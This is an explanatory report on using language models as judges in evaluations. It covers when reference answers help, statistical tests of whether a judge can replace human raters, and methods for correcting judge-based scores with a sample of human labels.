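| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore their performance. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored it for three of the four judges, but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that were still in force, up from none without the warning.

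It's unclear how far this result applies to reference answers. Shah and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference. A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead may reach the right verdict in such cases, but it will make errors when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong answer without identifying the error. In a pilot experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the citation and asked it to assess 24 answers that cited outdated standards. It objected to all 24, which would be a perfect score if only objections were counted, but it gave the right reason, that a newer standard had replaced the old one, for only 11.

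Another judge in the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations when it had both texts, about as many as much stronger models caught. Shah and colleagues had also prepared 48 matching answers that cited the same standards but were correct, because they concerned a date before the standards were replaced. Qwen objected to 43 of these as well, so it was apparently objecting to old standards regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the false alarms to 5.

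An answering model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and a reference that contains only the final answer won't reveal the flaws. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites olympiad-level proof problems so that each has a short answer, either a number or a symbol such as "≥". Its final-answer judge matched the human labels on every solution used for validation. Four other judges looked for flaws in the reasoning, such as logical gaps or a conclusion drawn from a few convenient examples.

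When Sheng and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as the right answer, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored only 8%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the judge that checked calculations was right only 71% of the time. The other three judges were right 91% to 96% of the time. Such a gap can arise because half of the problems offer six options, so a model can sometimes pick the right symbol without being able to prove anything.

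Whether this matters depends on the study's question. The final answer is enough if the study tests only whether models know facts, but a perfect match with the reference is weak evidence that they can construct a proof.

### Grading without a reference

A judge without a reference could solve the question first and then compare its own answer with the candidate answer. A simple model shows what errors to expect. Suppose that the judge can solve a share a of the questions, and that the answering model gets a share s of them right. Assume for now that these are independent. When the judge has the right answer, its verdict is right. When it has a wrong answer, it rejects every right candidate answer. It also accepts a wrong candidate answer if both models made the same mistake, which happens with probability m. Subtracting the wrong rejections from the wrong acceptances gives:

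> score error = (1 − a) × (m(1 − s) − s)

The judge makes errors only on questions it can't answer, so its grading accuracy depends directly on its ability to answer. If the judge solves 70% of the questions, the answering model gets 60% right, and m is 0.3, the score the judge gives the model is about 14 points too low. The score would be too high only if the answering model were usually wrong and often made the same mistakes as the judge.

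Real judges without references tend to err in the other direction, by being too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked 12 judges to rate single replies to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and a judge often gave the same reply different ratings on different runs. Most of these prompts had no single right answer, but Feng, Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without references are also too generous to wrong answers.

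One explanation is that judges often don't solve the question and only consider whether the answer looks right. Another is that the independence assumption is wrong. Questions that the judge gets wrong probably tend to be ones the answering model gets wrong too, so the judge has fewer right answers to reject and more shared mistakes to accept. These explanations could both be true, and the leniency of the 2024 trivia judges shows that providing a reference doesn't always fix the problem.

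Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench around the link between answering and judging. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They built the dataset as follows:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers.
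3. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered both rightly and wrongly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.
4. GPT-4o mini checked the answers again, and they removed those on which it disagreed with the program. In these cases, the program had usually rejected a right answer because of its format.

The result was 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style and a judge can't succeed by favouring one model's writing. The disadvantage is that the pairs are especially hard for GPT-4o, because the researchers chose questions it answered inconsistently.

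Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. It gets credit for choosing the right answer both times, or for choosing the right answer once and calling a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as wrong.

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. The score expected from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that tossed a coin each time would have to pick correctly twice and would score 25%. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0%. A judge with a consistent but baseless preference in each pair would score about 50%. A score of 50% could also come from a judge that reliably picked the right answer in a third of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest.

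Judges have improved greatly since then. If the two verdicts are equally common, the kappas that Norman and colleagues found on JudgeBench in 2026 correspond to accuracies between about 64% and 94%. These figures are directly comparable with the 2024 scores only if both treat contradictory verdicts in the same way, but the best judge clearly did far better than chance. Newer models may also have seen some of the questions and answers during training, since both come from public datasets, in which case they were working with something like a memorised reference.

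Correctness remains a common point of disagreement. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer, where two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. The 66.0% figure is low partly because judges who disagree about correctness often prefer different answers overall as a result.

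*JudgeProfile* also reports scores before and after an adjustment, and only the unadjusted scores are the judges' own. To adjust them, Cao and colleagues took each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and calculated the weights that best predicted the labels in each dataset. On separate test pairs, average agreement with the labels over 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of this gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where the published averages imply an increase of about 29 points. The answers in its pairs differed clearly in style, which made the labels easy to predict. A high score after such an adjustment therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

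### When to supply a reference, who should write it and how to check it

The main consideration is whether one reference, or a short list, can cover all the right answers.

| Kind of question | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| One right answer, such as a name or a number | The reference answer and its accepted variants |
| A few different right answers | The full list, and a statement of whether one is enough |
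| Many right answers that a program can test, such as computer code | Nothing, because the program should do the grading |
| Many right answers that no program can test | Relevant facts and grading criteria |

In the last case, a model answer may still be useful as an illustration, but the instructions should state that other answers can be equally good. Shah and colleagues' warning about the incomplete record had a similar purpose. It worked for three of their four judges but also led to more false alarms, so the team should test any such statement on right answers as well as wrong ones.

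A judge may not need a reference answer when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Solving x³ + x = 10 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that x = 2 is a solution by calculating 8 + 2. Answers to most factual questions can't be checked this way.

A person with access to a reliable source should write the reference, and a second person should confirm it. A judge that writes its own reference is in effect grading without one, and its verdict will be wrong whenever its reference is. If the answering model writes the reference, its mistakes will count as right answers. For difficult material, both people need expertise. Sheng and colleagues commissioned their test problems from International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and kept a problem only if a separate group of experts unanimously confirmed it.

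The writer should also record what the judge can't infer from the reference answer, including how specific a response has to be, whether its form matters and, for facts that change, the date on which the reference was true.

Besides a copy of the reference answer, two control items can show whether the judge is using the reference properly. *GPBam* includes the reference solution to a different case, which should get a very low score, and an answer that only restates the facts of the case. A high score for the restated facts would suggest that the judge gives credit for relevant vocabulary even when the answer contains no legal analysis.

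Controls can't show whether the reference is right. To check that, raters should look up the facts for a sample of answers without seeing the reference or the judge's verdict. Most of the sample should come from answers the judge rejected. At the rates Feng, Zhang and Chen found, about 30 of every 100 rejected answers would be right, while only about 4 of every 100 accepted answers would be wrong. Better references would produce fewer errors, but raters should still check the rejected answers first.

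When the raters find a correct answer that is missing from the references, the team should add it and regrade every model's answers to that question. Regrading only the answer that revealed the gap would favour the model that gave it. If the question turns out to be ambiguous, the team should remove it for all models.

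## How to decide whether the judge may replace a rater

After measuring agreement, the team still has to decide whether the judge agrees with raters closely enough to replace one. If two raters agree on 97% of answers and the judge agrees with a rater on 95%, the question is whether a gap of two points is small enough.

The agreement that even a good rater can reach depends on the task, so a fixed minimum, such as a chance-corrected agreement of 0.8, doesn't suit every task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, measured Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters of 20 datasets and found values from 0.01 to 0.90. On 17 of the 20, the raters fell below 0.8. On trivia, 0.8 is too lenient, because a judge at that level disagrees with raters about two and a half times as often as the raters disagree with one another.

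An ordinary significance test doesn't help much either. If it finds no significant difference between judge and rater, the sample may have been too small. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the judge is worse than a rater by at least a stated amount, called the *margin*. The judge passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. The outcome depends heavily on the margin, and the two main tests of this kind set it in almost opposite ways.

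### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose the older of the two in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the judge with each rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches that of the rater set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.
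2. Give the item a value d of 1 if the rater is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 if they tie.
3. Average d over the n items, and test whether the average is reliably below the margin ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The third step is a paired t-test. If d̄ is the average of d and s is its standard deviation, then:

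> t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A value well below zero favours the judge. The paper also defines an *advantage probability*, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the other raters as the rater is. Its average over all raters is a score for comparing judges.

The correction in the fourth step is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins. With m raters, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position i this limit:

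> (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three raters, the limits for the smallest, middle and largest p-values are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge wins against the rater with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and against every rater with a smaller p-value.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Their rule of thumb is a margin of 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.10 for crowd-workers. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money.

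### A worked example

Three raters grade 100 trivia answers and agree on every one. The judge gives a different verdict on 12. Whichever rater the team sets aside, the other two always match that rater, so the rater is closer on 12 answers and the judge ties on 88. The average of d is 0.12 and its standard deviation is 0.327. With a margin of 0.20:

> t = (0.12 − 0.20) / (0.327 / √100) ≈ −2.45

The p-value is about 0.008 for each of the three raters, which is below 0.027, so the judge wins against all of them and passes. With a margin of 0.15, t is about −0.92 and p is about 0.18, so the judge fails because it doesn't win against any rater.

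The judge was never closer to the other raters than a rater was, and it won only because the margin allowed for a loss of up to 20 points. If the raters were right, the judge made 12 mistakes where they made none.

With 100 answers and unanimous raters, a judge can make up to 13 mistakes and still pass at a margin of 0.20, 9 at 0.15 and 5 at 0.10. With more answers, it can pass with a higher share of mistakes, because the estimate is more certain. With 1,000 answers, the limit at 0.20 is 176 mistakes, or nearly 18%. The judge that failed at 0.15 would pass with about 440 answers if it kept making mistakes at the same rate.

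A fixed margin can therefore be too generous where people agree. The rule of thumb makes this worse because it sets the largest margin for experts, who usually agree most. But Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to choose another value if they can justify it, for instance because mistakes would have serious consequences.

Ties also cause trouble when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of the 100 answers are right, a judge that marks everything correct makes only ten mistakes, so it passes at a margin of 0.20. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The ten wrong answers then count as much as the 90 right ones. The average of d rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the judge fails at any sensible margin. Anyone who grades a strong model's answers needs this correction, because most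 of those answers will be right.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt. Only four of the six could process images.

| What the raters labelled | Raters | Margin | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews (CEBaB-S) | Crowd-workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
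| Sentiment in restaurant reviews (CEBaB-A) | Crowd-workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| How two associated words are related | Crowd-workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes in images | Crowd-workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
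| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Altogether, judges passed in 25 of 56 cases. Adding four examples to the prompt let two judges pass on SummEval as well, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which none passed.

A judge can fail because it is poor or because the data are too noisy to show that it is good, so the failures on MT-Bench don't mean that the judges were worse than people. Each comparison had only about two raters. Setting one aside usually left a single person as the standard, and that person's quirks add a lot of noise.

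A single verdict for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between the qualities being rated. On SummEval, most judges passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency, although consistency with the source article is the most factual of the four. Most models gave the top mark for consistency only about 30% of the time, far less often than the raters. Mistral 7B, whose marks were as skewed towards the top mark as the raters', passed on consistency, even though its scores across the whole dataset correlated with theirs at only 0.12. On the skin lesions, every judge passed on colour features but did poorly on the shape of the lesion.

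### A margin that shrinks as raters agree

AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, is a version of the older test designed for datasets in which different people label different items. Three of the six people who wrote it also devised the older test, which can't handle such datasets because it needs many labels from each rater. In one dataset of hate-speech ratings, for instance, 7,912 raters labelled about six of the test items each. Eleven of the 20 datasets in Omar and colleagues' study did not meet the older tests' requirements.

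AltRA-Test ignores who gave each label. It works by bootstrapping, repeating these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw a sample of items with replacement, as many as the dataset contains.
2. For each sampled item, draw three human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of its three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels (R_h) and over all the mixed panels (R_m).
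5. Record R_m − R_h + margin.

The judge passes if the recorded value is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. Formally, the 5th percentile of the values must be above zero. The margin is proportional to the raters' own disagreement:

> margin = c × (1 − R_h)

With the default c of 0.1, replacing one of three labels may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. The margin is 0.01 if human agreement is 0.9, and 0.07 if it is 0.3. For larger panels, the margin shrinks in proportion to panel size, because replacing one label makes less difference.

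Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulations where they knew the right labels and set how often the raters and the judge made mistakes. On tasks with four possible labels and 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. On tasks with only two possible labels, such as correct/incorrect grading, it accepted 82% of the better judges with 200 items, so a team grading trivia should plan for more than 200.

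The *Statistical Turing Test*, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), replaces each rater in turn with the judge, on every item, and checks whether the group's agreement stays about the same. The margin applies in both directions, so a judge fails if it makes the group either noticeably more or noticeably less consistent. The test suits researchers who want to reproduce how people vary, but it is a poor fit for a team that only wants labels at least as good as a rater's.

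For example, one of the 20 datasets, DICES-350, has 123 raters who judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, raised the panel's agreement from 0.20 to 0.22. It passed AltRA-Test but failed the Statistical Turing Test because the increase might have been larger than the margin allows.

### What each margin lets through

The two main tests use margins on different scales, but for a simple case we can convert both into accuracy. A panel of three labels has three pairs, and replacing one rater's label with the judge's changes two of them. If the judge uses each label about as often as the raters do, the replacement raises the panel's disagreement by two-thirds of the gap between judge–rater and rater–rater disagreement. AltRA-Test allows a rise of 10%, so the judge may disagree with a rater up to 15% more often than a second rater does.

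In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, two raters disagreed on about 3% of answers, which puts AltRA-Test's limit for a judge at about 3.5%. The three best judges disagreed with raters on about 5%, so they would fail that test however many answers the team collected. Given enough answers, they would pass the Alternative Annotator Test at any of the recommended margins. In that test, the judge can be further than a rater from the other raters only on answers where it and that rater disagree, so the average of d could not be more than about 0.05.

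Suppose that in yes/no grading, each of three raters is right with probability r and the judge is right with probability q. If their mistakes are independent and both verdicts are equally common, then d̄ = (2r − 1)(r − q). The table shows the accuracy a judge needs to pass each test when there are enough items to remove the uncertainty.

| Test and margin | Raters right 98.5% of the time | Raters right 75% of the time |
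|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test, 0.10 | 88% | 55% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, 0.15 | 83% | 45% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, 0.20 | 78% | 35% |
| AltRA-Test, c = 0.1 | 98% | 64% |

When the raters are accurate, the older test with a margin of 0.15 accepts a judge that makes 11 times as many mistakes as they do, while AltRA-Test accepts a judge only if it is almost as accurate as the raters. When the raters are inaccurate, the older test with the same margin accepts a judge that does worse than a coin toss, and even AltRA-Test accepts one that is 11 points less accurate than the raters.

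AltRA-Test can also be too strict. If the raters agree on everything, R_h is 1 and the margin is zero. The judge in the worked example would then fail, as it probably should, but so would a judge that made one mistake in 100. Strictly applied, the rule would fail even a judge that made no mistakes, because the recorded value would be exactly zero every time and the rule requires it to be above zero. Perfect agreement is rare in a large sample, but on a very simple task the result can depend on a handful of items.

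### How current judges did

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, each on the datasets whose format it could process, with up to 300 items per dataset. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, that rose to 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated because each judge got several attempts at the same items.

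Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompting method. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17, and Gemma 3 12B on 8 of 17. In 49 of the 71 passes with the step-by-step prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel did. In another 12, it agreed less, but within the margin.

Most of these datasets have no established right answers, so there is no way to check whether a judge that passes is also accurate. CIFAR-10H is an exception because each of its small photographs, which people sorted into ten categories, also has an official label. On average, a person matched the official label 94% of the time. Of 45 combinations of model and prompting method, eight of the nine that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the other 36 did.

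This is good evidence that the test tracks accuracy on an objective task, but it included few borderline cases. All eight passes came from Gemini models, and the other models were far behind. Their best mixed panel had an agreement of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for people alone, a gap of 0.04 when the margin was about 0.01.

The two main tests often give different results. On nine datasets that suited both, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases, with the older test's margin set to 0.10. They accepted similar numbers of judges overall, 44 for AltRA-Test and 42 for the older test, but on SummEval the older test accepted six of eleven judges and AltRA-Test only two. The four accepted only by the older test were all small open models. SummEval's lopsided scores produce many ties, which may explain the difference.

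### High human agreement does not make a task easy for a judge

It would be natural to expect judges to pass most often where people agree most. The results don't follow that pattern.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Human agreement | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How persuasive an argument is | 0.31 | None |
| CEBaB | Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 0.72 | All |
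| Flickr8k-Expert | How well a caption fits a photograph | 0.87 | None |
| Loneliness | How lonely the writer of a text is | 0.90 | None |

This is partly because both tests measure a judge against the raters, so more consistent raters are harder to match. People's ratings on CEBaB left room for improvement, since agreement rose from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79 when a model's rating replaced one of the three human ratings. This happened even with Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models in the study. The judges probably gave the rating most readers would choose, while individual crowd-workers were sometimes careless or harsh.

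On Flickr8k-Expert, the best judges failed narrowly. GPT-5.6 Terra, given a few examples, lowered agreement from 0.87 to 0.86. This drop is within the margin of 0.013, but the estimate was too uncertain to pass. The same judge passed the Alternative Annotator Test at 0.10. With a wider margin or more items, we might conclude that it rates captions about as well as the experts.

The failure on the loneliness dataset was much larger. In the best result, replacing a rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a few examples, lowered the panel's agreement from 0.90 to 0.69, a drop larger than any reasonable margin. That drop also understates how much less the model agrees with people than they agree with each other, because one of the three pairs in each mixed panel still consists of two people.

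The raters may have shared a convention, unknown to the judges, for using the five levels of loneliness. That would explain why adding five worked examples to a plain prompt raised agreement for all eleven judges (from 0.32 to 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Terra). People can agree closely because a question has an obvious answer or because they have learned to answer it the same way, and we can't tell which from the agreement figure alone.

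Rating loneliness is not a simple objective task, despite the high agreement, because nobody can establish the right level independently of the raters. CIFAR-10H is closer to a simple objective task, with an agreement of 0.88, and the best judges did pass on it. Only three of the 20 datasets had agreement above 0.8, which is too few to show how judges perform on such tasks in general.

None of this weakens the case for starting with simple tasks, but high agreement does not predict that a judge will pass.

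### When the result misleads

A pass is almost worthless if the raters are weak, because a team that recruits careless people can show that its judge does as well as they do. Neither test can detect the carelessness on its own. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to publish how well the raters agree with one another and, if agreement is low, to use more items and a margin below 0.10.

AltRA-Test has its own version of the problem, because its margin grows as raters disagree more. In simulations, a judge that assigned labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level, and they account for 39 of the 201 combinations. On one of these, a set of synthetic speech ratings with an agreement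 of 0.05, all seven judges passed with their best prompts, which shows only that they were no worse than raters who barely agreed with one another.

A variant of the older test, for teams with only one expert, treats that expert's labels as the standard and compares the judge with non-experts. Weak raters can distort this variant too, because the judge looks better when the non-experts are less suitable.

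Having too few items per rater usually causes unfair failures. Suppose a judge is exactly as good as a rater, and each is closer than the other to the remaining raters on a fifth of the items. With three raters and a margin of 0.10, the judge needs about 150 items for an even chance of beating that rater. On EPIC, a dataset of irony labels, AltRA-Test accepted nine of eleven judges and the older test accepted none. A likely reason is that the older test divides the labels among many raters, so each comparison uses few items.

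A very small sample can also produce a pass that means little. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which studies the internal activity of language models, used a judge to label patterns in that activity. For one labelling task, it compared the judge with three non-expert raters on 29 items. All four agreed on every item, and the paper reports that the judge passed at a margin of 0.10 and was "statistically indistinguishable" from the raters.

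Twenty-nine items is just below the minimum of 30 that Calderon and colleagues set for the t-test. The test wouldn't work here anyway, because with no disagreements the standard deviation is zero. A judge with a 10% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 29 items. The data are barely enough to rule out an error rate that high, and not enough to show that the judge is as accurate as people.

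None of these tests can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the raters, because the raters' labels are the only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always reproduces the majority verdict. If most raters are wrong about an answer, a judge that gets it right scores lower. On trivia, a faulty reference answer can easily mislead most raters.

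Omar and colleagues simulated raters and judges that tended towards the same wrong label. AltRA-Test still accepted all of the more accurate judges and only 2% of the less accurate ones. But the test only compares judges with raters, so it can't detect errors they share. Finding those errors requires checking some of the labels against an independent source.

A judge can pass on pooled data and still fail for some groups of raters. On DICES-350, four judges passed when the test drew labels from all the raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. The judges failed by small margins, and testing more groups raises the chance of at least one failure, so these results are weak evidence that the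 judges misrepresent any particular group.

The same applies to answering models. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tests how well models handle questions that contain false assumptions. It uses Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and justifies this with the Alternative Annotator Test, but Gemini 3 Flash is also one of the models that answered the questions. A pass on all the models' answers together would not show whether the judge is as strict with its own answers as with the other models'.

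A judge that passes can still be lenient. If all 12 mistakes in the worked example were wrong answers that the judge accepted, the score it gives would be 12 points too high. Correcting scores for such errors is a separate step.

### Choosing the margin

The recommended margins lie in the range where the choice of margin matters most. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four of their judges, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.30, and nearly all failed at margins below 0.05. Between those values, a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer. The team should therefore set the margin in advance and explain the choice.

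When raters almost always agree on a simple objective task, the margin is roughly the extra error rate the team would accept in exchange for cheaper grading. A margin of 0.2 allows about 20 extra mistakes per hundred answers, which is clearly too many if the study compares answering models that are five points apart. A margin of 0.03 to 0.05 would be easier to defend, though the right value depends on whether the mistakes affect all the models equally.

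Smaller margins need more answers. With 200 answers, unanimous raters and a margin of 0.05, the judge can make at most five mistakes and still pass the t-test. An exact binomial calculation, which is more reliable when mistakes are rare, allows only four. For the worked example at 0.20, the exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.025 instead of 0.008, so the judge still narrowly passes.

AltRA-Test replaces this choice with the constant c, which is easier to apply across different tasks but harder to relate to a study's needs. A 10% increase in disagreement may be trivial for one purpose and too much for another. The default of 0.1 comes from simulations that did not include the consequences of mistakes.

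Whichever test a team uses, the team should publish how much less accurate the judge is than the raters, as well as whether it passed. In the worked example, the judge made 12 more mistakes per hundred than the raters, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 20. A reader who can accept only five more mistakes per hundred would know that this judge is not good enough, even though it passed at the margin recommended for experts.

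## How to combine a judge with a small number of human labels

A team can have the judge grade every answer and people grade a random sample, then use the human grades to correct the judge's total. This can work even with a judge that would fail a test for replacing raters entirely. It is also useful with a judge that passes, because that judge can still be lenient.

### Correcting a yes/no score

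The correction needs the two error rates from the leniency model, which the team measures on the sample: the share of right answers that the judge accepts (TPR, also called *sensitivity*) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (TNR, or *specificity*). If s is the true share of right answers, the judge accepts some of those and also some of the wrong ones:

> observed rate = sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

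Solving for s gives the correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose a judge marks 70% of answers correct, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.75. The corrected score is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.45/0.73, or about 62%. To check this, take 1,000 answers of which 616 are right. The judge accepts 604 of those and 96 of the 384 wrong ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

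The denominator, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It equals Pc in the leniency model. Dividing by a small index magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction is unreliable when the judge is poor.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

The two error rates are estimates. Suppose the team has 200 answers graded by both the human raters and the judge, and 2,000 graded only by the judge. Specificity is estimated only from the wrong answers, which are about 77 of the 200, so the estimate of 0.75 has a margin of about ±0.10. At a specificity of 0.65 the corrected score would be 56%, and at 0.85 it would be 66%.

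Lee and colleagues therefore include both error rates in the variance of the corrected score. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, it is

> [ j(1 − j)/n + (1 − s)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + s² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here j is the observed rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled sample. In the example, the 95% margin is about ±6 points, whereas treating the error rates as exact would give ±3.

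The team could also ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels alone, which would give a margin of about ±7 points, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts have helped very little. Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates must be at least about 0.85, and even at 0.90 the correction helps only if the true score is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

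Their paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is an unusually easy case. The judge has a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of the answers, as it would if every answer were wrong, so the corrected score is 0 and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50%, an interval that narrow would take nearly 900 labels split equally between right and wrong answers, or about 700 with the best split. Without the judge, about 340 labels would be enough.

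### Error rates from another answering model

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every answering model would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even if the models differ in accuracy, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. That is a strong assumption, since several judges in the trivia study were much more lenient with Llama 2 13B Chat than with other models.

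*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can fail badly. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's percentage-point lead in biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
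| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. In the leniency model, a judge with the same error rates on both models reports the true gap multiplied by its index, Pc, so a shared correction divides the raw gap by Pc. If Pc is positive, this can widen the gap but can't reverse it, so when the raw verdicts put the wrong model first, the corrected ones do too. Here the judge's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

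Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each answering model and the difference between them, both with intervals. A clear difference rules out using a shared correction for both models, but a shared correction can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically level.

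### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures the judge's score error directly. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the gap between the raters and the judge on the labelled sample:

> estimate = judge's score on the unlabelled answers + (raters' score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

If the judge accepts 70% of the 2,000 unlabelled answers and 71% of the 200 sampled ones, and the raters accept 62% of the sample, the estimated human acceptance rate is 70 + (62 − 71) = 61%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method works even with a biased judge, because the human labels remove the bias and each extra judge verdict only reduces the noise. The method also works for graded scores.

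A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

> estimate = raters' score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 the judge's verdicts drop out. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human labels, so a poor judge gets little weight. The methods compare as follows on the running example.

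| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.5 points |
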